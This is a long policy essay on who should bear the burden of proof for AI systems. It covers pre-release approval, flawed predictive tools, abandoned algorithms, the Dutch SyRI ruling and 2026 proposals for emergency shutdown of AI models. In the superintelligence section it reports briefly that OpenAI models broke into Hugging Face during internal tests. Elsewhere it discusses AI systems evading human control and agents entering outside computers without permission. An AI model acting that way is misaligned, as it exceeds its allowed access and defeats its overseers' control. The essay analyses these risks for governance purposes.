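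A stronger version came out of a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They said the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. The EU's chemicals law works this way for much of what it covers. Under its "no data, no market" rule, a manufacturer that can't supply the required safety data may not sell the chemical.

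The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a model can help design both new antibiotics and new pathogens. Releasing it might lead to an outbreak, while withholding it might let people die of infections that existing drugs no longer cure. If a possibility of serious harm is enough to forbid a choice, the developer may neither release the model nor withhold it. Sunstein thought people miss this because they look only at the dangers of whatever is new.

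Defenders have answered by narrowing the principle. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) would apply it only where nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, one option has an unacceptable worst case, and people would give up fairly little by avoiding that option. The antibiotics model might fail the last condition. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), required consistency, meaning that the principle cannot justify a precaution it would also forbid under the same standard of evidence. If biologists have good evidence that the model could help make a pathogen, and only a vague hope that it will find an antibiotic, the principle supports withholding it. If the evidence is equally vague on both sides, the principle supports neither withholding the model nor releasing it.

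Sunstein's objection seems decisive against a rule that forbids any new system that might do harm. It is much weaker against a rule that sets a threshold for a specific class of systems, because under that rule not every conceivable harm is a reason to stop. Because of the objection, though, the rule's supporters still have to count the people harmed by the delay.

### Approval before sale

In 1937 a company in the United States sold a liquid medicine without testing whether it was toxic, and more than 100 people died. According to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, no law then governed the safety of such medicines. In response, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power in 1938 to review drugs before companies could market them. Since 1962, manufacturers have also had to show that a drug works.

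Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department, proposed something similar for software. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2016) wrote that an agency could keep especially complex and risky algorithms off the market until trials had proved their safety and efficacy. In the longer law review article of the same name, Tutt suggested that a self-driving car might have to match the safety per mile of a typical vehicle driven in 2012. The agency could also approve a system for limited use, such as cruise control on highways only, and penalise a company that sold it for anything else.

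Tutt favored acting before release because lawsuits come too late and the right defendant is hard to identify. An algorithm might make a terrible mistake very rarely, or do slow damage that nobody traces back to it. He would have left most software alone because its mistakes, such as recommending the wrong film, endanger nobody.

The proposal is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because a drug company asks for approval to treat a particular disease, whereas a chatbot has no fixed use. Approval for limited uses would help a hospital that only wanted to summarise letters, but it wouldn't help much with a model that the public can use at home.

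Some AI already needs this kind of permission. The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but for about 96% of them the manufacturer mainly had to show that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That is much less than a manufacturer has to prove for a new drug. Small differences can also add up over a long chain of "equivalent" devices, as they can when each AI model is compared with its competitors.

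Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration might let companies release advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug", according to Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, responded with a pledge to empower innovators rather than bureaucracy. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the government gets no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finished the testing framework in August but still had not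 published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A developer may learn something useful from such a review, but the developer bears no burden of proof because it can release the model whatever the reviewers conclude.

### Programs that predict what people will do

Wang and Kapoor, with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, would apply the burden of proof to a whole category of systems already in common use. They use the term "predictive optimization" for decisions about individuals based on machine-learning predictions of their future. COMPAS, a program that helps American judges decide whom to release before trial, is one example. The term excludes a program that only applies a welfare agency's written rules, because it doesn't predict anything.

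Wang and colleagues collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages. They checked eight with serious consequences, including tools for hiring, lending and investigating families, for seven flaws. One flaw is that developers often predict something easy to measure in place of what matters. For example, a health program from the company Optum used patients' predicted costs as a measure of their needs, although people with poor access to care cost less without being healthier. Another flaw is that acting on a prediction can change the outcome. If a judge sets a higher bail because a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, the higher bail may make reoffending more likely.

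A third flaw is that the people in the training data may differ from the people the program judges. In some places that used the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool. A score that meant a 10% risk in the original data might mean about 1% in those places, so judges would detain many people who posed little danger.

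Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every case, and argued that engineers can't fix the flaws without giving up what makes the approach attractive. They concluded that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", and that the people who want to use such a system should have to answer each objection, rather than civil society groups having to show repeatedly that these systems fail. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they dropped that phrase and wrote that the concerns cause the approach "to fail on its own terms". They still placed the burden of evidence on developers.

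The evidence is a little weaker than 56 findings out of 56 suggests. For many of the combinations it was partial or circumstantial, sometimes because the company had published little. Wang and colleagues also chose their eight cases because the consequences were serious, so the sample can't show how the average system performs. Their better argument is that the flaws come from the method. If that is right, a new system probably has them too, and it is reasonable to ask its developer why the system would be an exception.

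A harder objection is that if a court rejects a risk tool, a judge will still decide who goes to jail, and nobody has ever asked judges to prove their accuracy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is noisy and biased. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including abandoning the decision process, would cause other serious harms. They suggest alternatives such as a lottery among all applicants who meet a minimum standard, which could work for college places but would be hard to justify for setting bail.

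To overcome the presumption, Wang and colleagues would require more justification from a government than from a private firm, and more where the consequences are severe or people can't go elsewhere. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday would need very little justification, while a welfare office that stops payments would need a great deal because claimants can't apply to another one.

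The burden can also apply to each decision instead of the whole system. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that high average accuracy does not show that a rule suits a particular person. If a fraud program is right about 99% of 50,000 claimants, it is wrong about 500. Where the potential harm is serious, they argue, an official should presume that the person is an exception, and act against them only when sufficiently confident that they aren't. Much as Heyns did when he objected to autonomous weapons, Cen and Raghavan point to a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender. Their approach would let the office use the program, but an official would have to examine each case properly before stopping payments, which would remove much of the saving that made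 the program attractive.

### Superintelligence and the AI Threat Prevention Act

The rule's most ambitious form applies before anyone has built the system. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

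The first condition is about evidence, but the second is about public consent, which no laboratory result can provide. A company might persuade every relevant scientist and still lose a referendum. The statement therefore requires more than proof of safety, which seems defensible for a technology that would affect everyone. It also doesn't name anyone to judge when scientists agree or how strongly the public must be in favour, which a law would have to do.

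One reason to prohibit development, and not only release, is that a sufficiently capable system could do damage before any regulator had seen its test results. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. However, developers would then have to show that a system would be safe without building it. They could rely only on theory and on evidence from weaker models, which might behave differently. Such evidence may not be able to produce a consensus.

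The Sanders bill would remove this difficulty by making the ban permanent, but its broad definition of superintelligence would create another. MeriTalk reports that the bill would cover any system that matched or exceeded human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Depending on the tasks chosen, a court might find that models already on sale qualify. A permanent ban needs a narrower definition than a conditional one, because a developer whose system was banned by mistake could never get the ban lifted by showing that the system was safe.

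The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal by Hamza Chaudhry published on December 4, 2026, combines the two kinds of rule. It would require independent safety testing before advanced AI systems are "used or deployed", and would ban the most dangerous systems outright. The Institute is concerned about cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and systems that evade human control, and points out that no federal law requires anyone to evaluate these risks before release.

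Requiring tests before use as well as before deployment matters because a company may run a model internally for months before selling it. Such a law works as a rule of rejection only if a failed test blocks the system, as it could under the Institute's earlier proposal for auditors who can prohibit a release. If the company can fail the test and carry on, the law only imposes a procedure.

The outright bans make sense for systems too dangerous even to test, but someone would first have to show that a system belongs in the banned class. If the government had to prove that, the burden of proof would return to the public for the systems that worry the Institute most. A legislature could avoid this by presuming that any model above a certain size belongs in that class unless its developer shows otherwise.

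### What waiting costs

The best-known evidence against waiting comes from a study of driverless cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing the cars onto the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They simulated many futures, in which people adopted the cars and engineers improved them at different speeds. Over the long run, introducing the cars earlier saved more lives in every simulated future, and in many it saved over half a million more.

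The size of that figure is less surprising given how much people drive. Traffic accidents killed roughly 35,000 Americans a year at the time, so making every car 10% safer would save about 3,500 lives a year. Developers would also learn from the cars on the road. A country that waits decades for a 90% improvement goes without both benefits in the meantime.

Kalra and Groves's result is a strong argument against a very strict threshold, but a much weaker one against making developers prove that they meet a modest threshold. Tutt's suggested standard, a typical car from 2012, is close to the permissive policy in the simulation. But proof takes time. The simulation assumes that the cars are 10% safer, whereas a regulator would have to find that out, and Kalra had shown a year earlier that it takes many millions of miles of driving to establish even that a fleet is no worse than human drivers.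 A regulator that insisted on near certainty could cause much of the delay that Kalra and Groves warn about, even if its threshold were modest.

A standard clinical trial gives a useless drug about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, calculates what that chance should be to minimise the total expected harm to patients from approving bad drugs and rejecting good ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best figure was roughly 25%. For prostate cancer it was a little over 1%, so the usual standard was slightly too lax.

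This is evidence against a single standard of proof, but it doesn't show that regulators are too cautious in general. For AI, it would suggest requiring less evidence where people are dying for lack of a good alternative, and more where existing methods work well. The analogy is limited because a cancer patient who takes a doubtful drug bears the risk and may also benefit, while someone who dies in an outbreak that a model helped cause may never have used the model. The number of patients who take a drug also limits how many people it can kill, and an outbreak has no such limit.

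The newsletter Out of Control argues more bluntly against an "FDA for AI". It notes that the FDA approved propranolol, an early beta blocker for heart conditions, three years after Europe did, and claims, without giving a source, that such delays kill thousands of people a year. Its account of the incentives is more convincing. The public blames officials when an approved drug kills people but rarely notices those who die while a good drug waits for approval, so officials have a reason to be too slow.

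They also object that drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. A year-long review could therefore outlast the product. Once such a system was running, however, new models would keep coming out of review. Users would still have AI, but it would always be about a year behind, which could be a major loss when models improve quickly. A more serious problem is that start-ups, unlike large companies, often can't afford to wait. A rule could exempt small models, as the FRONTIER Act would, but that helps only companies whose models stay small.

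### When a year of testing is worth it

Suppose that releasing a system now would save 100 lives over the next year, but there is a chance *p* that the system is dangerous and would eventually kill 10,000 people. A year of testing would catch half of the dangerous systems, and the regulator would reject those.

Waiting costs 100 lives and prevents, on average,

*p* × 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000*p* deaths.

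The two are equal when *p* = 100 / 5,000, or 2%. If the chance of danger is higher than that, waiting saves lives on balance. (The exact figure is slightly lower if a dangerous system would not have saved the 100 people either.)

Changing one number at a time moves the result a long way:

| What changes | Waiting pays if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| Waiting forgoes 10 lives | 0.2% |
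| Waiting forgoes 1,000 lives | 20% |
| A dangerous system would kill 1,000 people | 20% |
| A dangerous system would kill 1 million people | 0.02% |
| Testing catches 10% of dangerous systems | 10% |
| Testing catches 90% of dangerous systems | about 1.1% |

If the tests catch nothing, waiting is never worthwhile, however dangerous the system might be. People who call for delay therefore need to say what the developer or regulator will do with the time.

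Tests can also wrongly reject safe systems. If they reject one safe system in ten, and each would have saved 500 lives over its lifetime, the expected deaths from waiting increase by about 50 and the break-even point rises to about 3%.

The calculation also shows when to stop testing. If the initial chance of danger is 5%, the first year of testing prevents 250 expected deaths, clearly more than the 100 expected from a year's delay. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2.6%. A second year that catches half of the remaining dangerous systems would prevent about 128 deaths, so it is still just worthwhile. After another pass, the chance is about 1.3% and a third year would prevent only about 65 deaths, so the regulator should allow the release. A good test should eventually persuade supporters of waiting that the system is safe enough to release. They sometimes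 treat a clean result only as a reason to look harder, which is reasonable if they doubt the test.

The case for waiting is weaker if someone can stop the harm once it starts. Suppose a dangerous system would kill 10,000 people gradually, but its developer would notice and withdraw it after 1,000 deaths. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above 20%. Similarly, a bank that wrongly refuses loans but can later repair nine-tenths of the damage has much less reason to delay a useful program. Early release also produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot. None of this helps if the harm comes all at once, as it might in a pandemic, or if nobody would trace it to the system.

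Nobody knows the true value of *p* for a new frontier model, and well-informed people might put it anywhere from 0.5% to 10%. With estimates that far apart, the calculation alone can't settle whether to wait, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer bears it, the system stays off the market until the developer shows that *p* is below 2%, whereas if critics bear it, the system can be sold until they show that *p* is above 2%.

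### Rivals who do not wait

The example suggests that a careful developer can still prevent deaths by waiting when its competitors don't, contrary to a common objection, though it would prevent fewer. Suppose a rival would step in and provide 80% of the benefit. Waiting would then mean 20 lives lost instead of 100. If the rival's system would also cause 80% of the deaths, waiting would prevent 1,000*p* deaths instead of 5,000*p*. Both figures fall by the same proportion, so the break-even point is still 2%.

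Competition weakens the case for waiting when rivals would reproduce more of the harm than of the benefit. If the rival in the example sold mainly to criminals, causing 80% of the deaths but saving nobody, waiting would be better only above 10%. A developer that cites competition as a reason not to wait should be able to explain why its own rivals would have this effect. Anthropic has offered a different reason, that a developer that falls behind can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The calculation does not include this.

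A legal rule deals with part of the problem because it applies to every company that sells in the country. It can't stop a foreign laboratory from building a dangerous system, but it can keep that laboratory's products out of the domestic market. Keeping them out would protect people from a bad hiring program but not from a pathogen made abroad.

### Thresholds that nobody can meet

Some systems can never meet the threshold because their task makes no sense. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) uses "Impossible AI" for systems claimed to do what no AI could ever do, such as reading a person's criminality from their face. A face cannot reveal criminality, so no supplier will ever show that its program detects it accurately. A rule that rejects the program until the supplier proves otherwise is in effect a permanent ban, but it excludes nothing useful.

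A plain ban may still be better in such cases. When the EU first proposed only disclosure and privacy rules for emotion recognition, critics warned that this might legitimise a practice with little scientific basis. A conditional rule carries some of the same risk, since it implies that a better version might pass. But experts have often been wrong about what computers would never do. The claim that no system could ever meet the threshold is much stronger when there is nothing real to detect than when present systems merely perform badly.

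A different problem arises when a safe system could exist but nobody knows how to prove it is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, warned that the framework's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. If Congress required new frontier models to pass such evaluations before release, none could be released, safe or not, until someone invented the methods.

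Supporters of the rule can reply that the lack of credible tests is a reason to develop them. A company that can't sell its model without a credible test will fund research on tests, whereas a company that may sell until someone proves harm is better off not knowing whether its model is harmful. Relying on this incentive alone would be a mistake, because some proofs may be impossible however much a company spends. A legislature that requires test results showing less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe has in effect banned the technology.

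A fair version of the rule would therefore state in advance what evidence is enough, and a careful developer should be able to obtain that evidence. Arkin's condition for autonomous weapons, that they must obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, is demanding but describes a result that someone could observe. For systems that are hard to test in a laboratory, a regulator could allow a small release first and a larger one if it goes well, as in drug trials. Staged release works better for gradual harms than for sudden ones.

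The welfare office can get its evidence more easily by running the fraud program for a year without acting on the predictions. Caseworkers would decide as before, and the office would investigate a random sample of the claimants the program flags. The supplier could pay for the investigations, and no honest claimant would lose a payment because of the program while the office learned how often the program wrongly flags people.

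## Who may reject a system already in use, and on what proof

The welfare office could reject the fraud program before buying it without losing anything it already had. If it had bought the program three years ago, it might since have let most of its investigators go. Critics would now have actual cases of harm to cite, such as a mother who went two months without payments. But switching the program off would leave few people to look for fraud until the office had trained new staff.

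In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, dismissed its helpline staff. Activists then showed on social media that its chatbot, Tessa, gave harmful advice to people with eating disorders. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that a NEDA vice president accused one woman of lying about this and later retracted the accusation. NEDA switched Tessa off, which left people who had relied on the helpline without either the helpline or the chatbot.

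Users can also become attached to a system. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days.

If having many users protected a system from withdrawal, though, a company could make a dangerous product hard to withdraw by releasing it widely before anyone had tested it. Users' dependence on a system is a better reason to withdraw it gradually than to keep it. In 1977 the US health secretary, Joseph Califano, used an emergency power to take the diabetes drug phenformin off the general market because it could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. He allowed about 90 days for doctors to move patients to other treatments.

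Using a system also produces evidence of harm, but critics may have trouble getting it. In Jordan, officials refuse to release the poverty indicators used by an algorithm that allocates cash assistance. In Missouri, critics of a proposed home-care algorithm had to collect their own data. Legal aid groups and researchers asked nurses to fill in assessments, then used them to estimate how the algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.

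### How 24 systems came to an end

Johnson and colleagues studied what they call algorithm abandonment, which happens when an organisation stops designing, developing or using a system because of its actual or potential harms. They started with cases they knew from research, searched the web, consulted experts, and read every incident posted before 2024 in three public databases. They also deliberately looked for cases outside the West. They chose 40 cases that covered many fields and had enough public documentation, and stopped adding more when further cases revealed no new themes. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems.

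Unsuccessful campaigns are less likely to attract publicity, so the share of all such campaigns that succeed may be lower than 60%. Johnson and colleagues also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer dropped it. For example, dozens of American police departments have used PredPol to predict crime, and some of them kept it.

Most of the 24 systems ended because the organisation that built or used them chose to stop. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool for predicting child maltreatment, but halted it two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. The few organisations that explained their decisions publicly often cited harm, but Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders or finances sometimes mattered too.

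Courts and government agencies took much longer to end a system, often several years. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received, and nobody in the state government could explain to one of them why she had lost hours. The state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a court invalidated it. Lawyers for people in a similar case in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement. These delays arise partly because the cases that reach court usually involve organisations that don't readily admit a problem.

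Many organisations tried to repair their systems first. Epic rebuilt its sepsis predictor with different inputs and a different target, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. That was a sensible response to the complaint that the tool predicted badly. But repair doesn't help when people object to a system's purpose. Tenants in a Brooklyn apartment complex fought their landlord's plan to control entry with facial recognition, which would have recorded when they came home even if it never misidentified anyone.

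People often disagree about that second kind of objection. In one survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 60% of Indian respondents supported using facial recognition to identify protesters. Campaigners against such a system therefore can't assume they speak for the public.

Stopping a system also doesn't undo what it has done. In most of the cases where an organisation abandoned a system after using it, nobody reconsidered the system's past decisions. British exam boards were an exception and replaced all the A-level grades an algorithm had assigned in 2020. The Arkansas government paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, but hundreds of others got nothing.

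### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

The Dutch government used a program called SyRI, short for "system risk indication", to flag people for investigation of possible benefit or tax fraud. It combined government records about work, income, debts, housing and benefits. The authorities used it only in what they considered problem neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and two well-known writers sued in 2018, and a trade union joined them.

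In *NJCM v. The Netherlands*, the District Court of The Hague ruled against the government on February 5, 2020, without requiring proof that officials had disobeyed the statute that authorised SyRI. Dutch judges can set aside a statute that conflicts with a binding treaty, though they may not test it against the constitution. The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a government interfere with private life only where necessary in a democratic society.

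The judges accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in fighting fraud and could use new technology to do it. But the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, and the law didn't require it to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. People therefore couldn't defend themselves, and the court couldn't check whether the program discriminated against poor people or immigrants. The court concluded that the legislation didn't fairly balance fighting fraud against protecting privacy, and declared the relevant provisions not binding.

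The court therefore found the legal basis for SyRI unlawful. It did not decide whether the program caught many cheats or whether ordinary investigators would have done better. Johnson and colleagues describe a Dutch privacy ruling as concerning an algorithm that falsely predicted fraud by thousands of people, but that description better fits the separate childcare benefits scandal. In the SyRI case, the program's secrecy was enough for the claimants to win without proving any false accusation.

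The mayor of Rotterdam had already stopped his city's SyRI project in 2019 without a court order, but other cities were still free to continue. The court's ruling applied to the whole country, and the government did not appeal. However, a court can only enforce limits that already exist in law, and a legislature can try again with a better statute. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a wider law on sharing data, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

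### Whose decision it should be

Each of the people and institutions that might stop a system has some claim to do so.

| Who decides | Why others might respect the decision | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It knows the system best and is responsible for it | It earns money from the system |
| Employee | They see evidence that outsiders don't | Nobody chose them, and they may see only part of it |
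| Buyer | It knows its own needs and pays for the system | The people it uses the system on may have no say |
| Regulator | The legislature gave it the task and it employs experts | Industry or politicians may influence it |
| Court | It is independent, hears both sides and gives reasons | It depends on somebody bringing a case |
| Legislature | Voters can remove its members | It is slow, and a majority may neglect a minority |

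Developers have a better claim to stop a system than to keep it in use. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies were objecting to companies' power to keep systems in use when they asked senators to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, similarly said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Neither argument justifies preventing a developer from withdrawing a model it distrusts, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

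Employees can put pressure on a developer. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the US military, and Google let the contract expire. Such pressure seems fair, since nobody has to help build something they find wrong. But an engineer who secretly disabled an assistant with 20 million users would be imposing one person's judgement on all of them. It is usually better for employees to pass their evidence to somebody with authority. An expert panel advising California proposed extending the state's protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

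Legislators have the best claim to set a threshold for everybody, but they can't examine every model. A regulator can, and judges can check whether it applied the threshold correctly. Judges are less suited to choosing the threshold because they see one dispute at a time and weren't elected to decide how many deaths society should accept.

A regulator also needs evidence from someone independent of the developer. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The California panel suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* that Anthropic would have companies pay into a state-run fund instead of paying auditors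 directly, which the state could do while also assigning the auditors.

### Stopping a company that has broken no rule

Many people are alarmed that a regulator could shut down a lawful product. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that the rule of law requires governments to follow rules they have announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how officials will use their power. A developer that followed every published rule could not have foreseen losing its product. An official could also abuse the power to shut down lawful products, for example by threatening to suspend a chatbot that criticises the president.

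British workplace inspectors have had a power like this since 1974. A Health and Safety Executive inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious injury can prohibit it immediately, whether or not the company has broken a safety law. The inspector must state what creates the risk. The company can appeal to a tribunal, but the prohibition normally stays in force until the tribunal decides.

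In 2013 HSE inspectors on a Chevron installation in the North Sea thought corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck unsafe, and prohibited their use. Chevron had the metal tested and found that nobody had been in danger of falling through. In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that the tribunal could consider these results even though the inspectors hadn't had them. So inspectors can act on a reasonable fear, and a company can get the prohibition cancelled by showing that the fear was mistaken.

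An appeal is much less useful without published criteria. If a statute lets a regulator stop any model it considers "unsafe", a judge can review little more than whether the regulator sincerely thought so. If the statute instead applies to a model that has attacked outside computers and can't be reliably contained by its developer, the judge can examine both facts. Written reasons also help, because the company then knows what it has to disprove or fix.

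A start-up that loses its only product for six months may go bankrupt before it wins its appeal, whereas Chevron could survive without some stairways. A time limit reduces that danger. If an order expires after two weeks unless the regulator produces better evidence, the regulator can't win by doing nothing. The rule must also limit renewals, or officials could keep a product off the market indefinitely with a series of two-week orders.

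These safeguards address most of the objection, but they can't make the power perfectly predictable, because it exists to deal with dangers the rule-makers missed.

### How strong the proof should be

In most civil cases, a court accepts a claim if it is more likely than not to be true. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is usually worse than acquitting a guilty one. The legal scholar John Kaplan expressed this reasoning mathematically in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). Applied to an AI system, it means stopping the system when the probability *p* that it is dangerous satisfies

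*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*),

where *W* is the cost of wrongly stopping a safe system and *L* is the cost of wrongly leaving a dangerous one running. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the standard is 50%. If leaving a dangerous system running is nine times worse, it falls to 10%.

Wrongly stopping a system does more harm when people depend on it, so stopping it requires stronger proof. A short suspension requires less proof than a permanent withdrawal because it does less harm. Suppose the assistant with 20 million users saves 60 lives a year and causes 20 deaths. Suspending it for a month would then result in a net loss of about 3.3 lives. Suppose also that an update might contain a fault that would kill another 100 people during that month, after which engineers would fix it. Suspension is worthwhile if the chance of the fault exceeds 3.3%. Withdrawing the assistant for a whole year would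 result in a net loss of 40 lives, so the chance would have to exceed 40%.

American courts already distinguish between temporary and final orders. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side, and it normally expires within 14 days. For a longer order while the case continues, the judge considers who is likely to win, whether the harm would be irreparable, and how an order would affect both sides and the public. Although courts took years in the abandonment study, a judge could act the same day in an emergency if the government had evidence ready and the law gave it grounds to ask.

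### The proposals of autumn 2026

American politicians and Anthropic have proposed several ways to stop dangerous models. None of the recent proposals from California and Congress had become law by November 23, when Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* appeared.

California Governor Gavin Newsom published his panel's recommendations on November 18. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Lost Coast Outpost reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate beforehand that they could shut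 those systems down, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

A draft under negotiation in the US Senate would let the federal government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which is based on Reuters reporting. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

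In the House, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, which would create emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An earlier bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

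Under the federal bill that Anthropic circulated, the Commerce Department would first have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill applies only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

| Proposal | Trigger | Standard of proof | When the company can contest it |
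|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | An emergency that the company won't contain | None in the governor's list of proposals | No procedure in that list |
| Senate draft | The government judges an advanced model unsafe | Senators were still discussing the extent of the power | In federal court, after the decision |
| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | None in the sponsors' announcement | The sponsors promise due process |
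| Anthropic's federal bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government must convince a court | Before a court blocks the model |

Whether officials must go to court before stopping a model matters most when the model is already doing damage. If an AI agent is breaking into hospital computers, even a day's delay is harmful, and an official should be able to stop it and defend the decision afterwards. If evaluators fear that a model due for release next month could help build a weapon, the government has time to ask a judge first. One law could cover both situations.

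Requiring the risk to be imminent is harder to defend. Suppose testers are 90% sure that criminals will use a model to cause a disaster within a year, but can't say in which month. A court might find that the disaster isn't imminent, and by the time it is, it may be hard to prevent. In an October letter to Newsom, Anthropic proposed that California use a somewhat looser test, a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The attorney general would have to persuade a court, which could then stop a model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's recommendations to Newsom supported shutdown controls but not such court orders.

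Critics accused Anthropic of letting technology companies dictate acceptable body counts, according to Tech Times UK. Any threshold defined by an amount of harm tolerates some harm, so tolerating harm is not by itself a good objection. It is more troubling that a company proposed a threshold that would protect its own products from most government action.

The proposals with broader wording have the opposite weakness, since officials could interpret "emergency" or "serious and immediate danger" in many ways. Bureau of AI complains that the triggers are undefined and the controls untested. But Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praised the California report for its detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers, according to Newsroom America. A testable trigger might be that an AI agent has entered an outside system without permission and its developer can't show within six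 hours that the agent has stopped.

A shutdown also needn't affect every user. Anthropic told Newsom that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort, and suggested narrower steps such as turning off one agent or cutting off one customer. A narrower order would harm fewer people if it were mistaken, so it could require less proof.

California's proposals may advance first. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still collecting comments on their text.

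### Who could stop the assistant

The assistant with 20 million users causes about 20 deaths a year, each in a separate incident. The Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act would not apply to it, because they cover only the most advanced models and its abilities are ordinary. California's emergency power probably wouldn't apply either, unless officials treated a steady series of deaths as an emergency and the company refused to act. The state's proposed baseline standards might help more, since they would cover all AI developers, but only if they addressed this kind of injury.

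Anthropic's bill would apply only if a court added the deaths together. The total would pass 50 after about two and a half years, but the court would still have to find the risk imminent and catastrophic. California's existing law counts only deaths and serious injuries from a single incident, and a court that read Anthropic's bill the same way would not apply it to the assistant. Califano's order against phenformin shows that emergency powers can cover scattered deaths, but the drug law he used required an "imminent hazard" to public health and set no minimum number of victims in one event.

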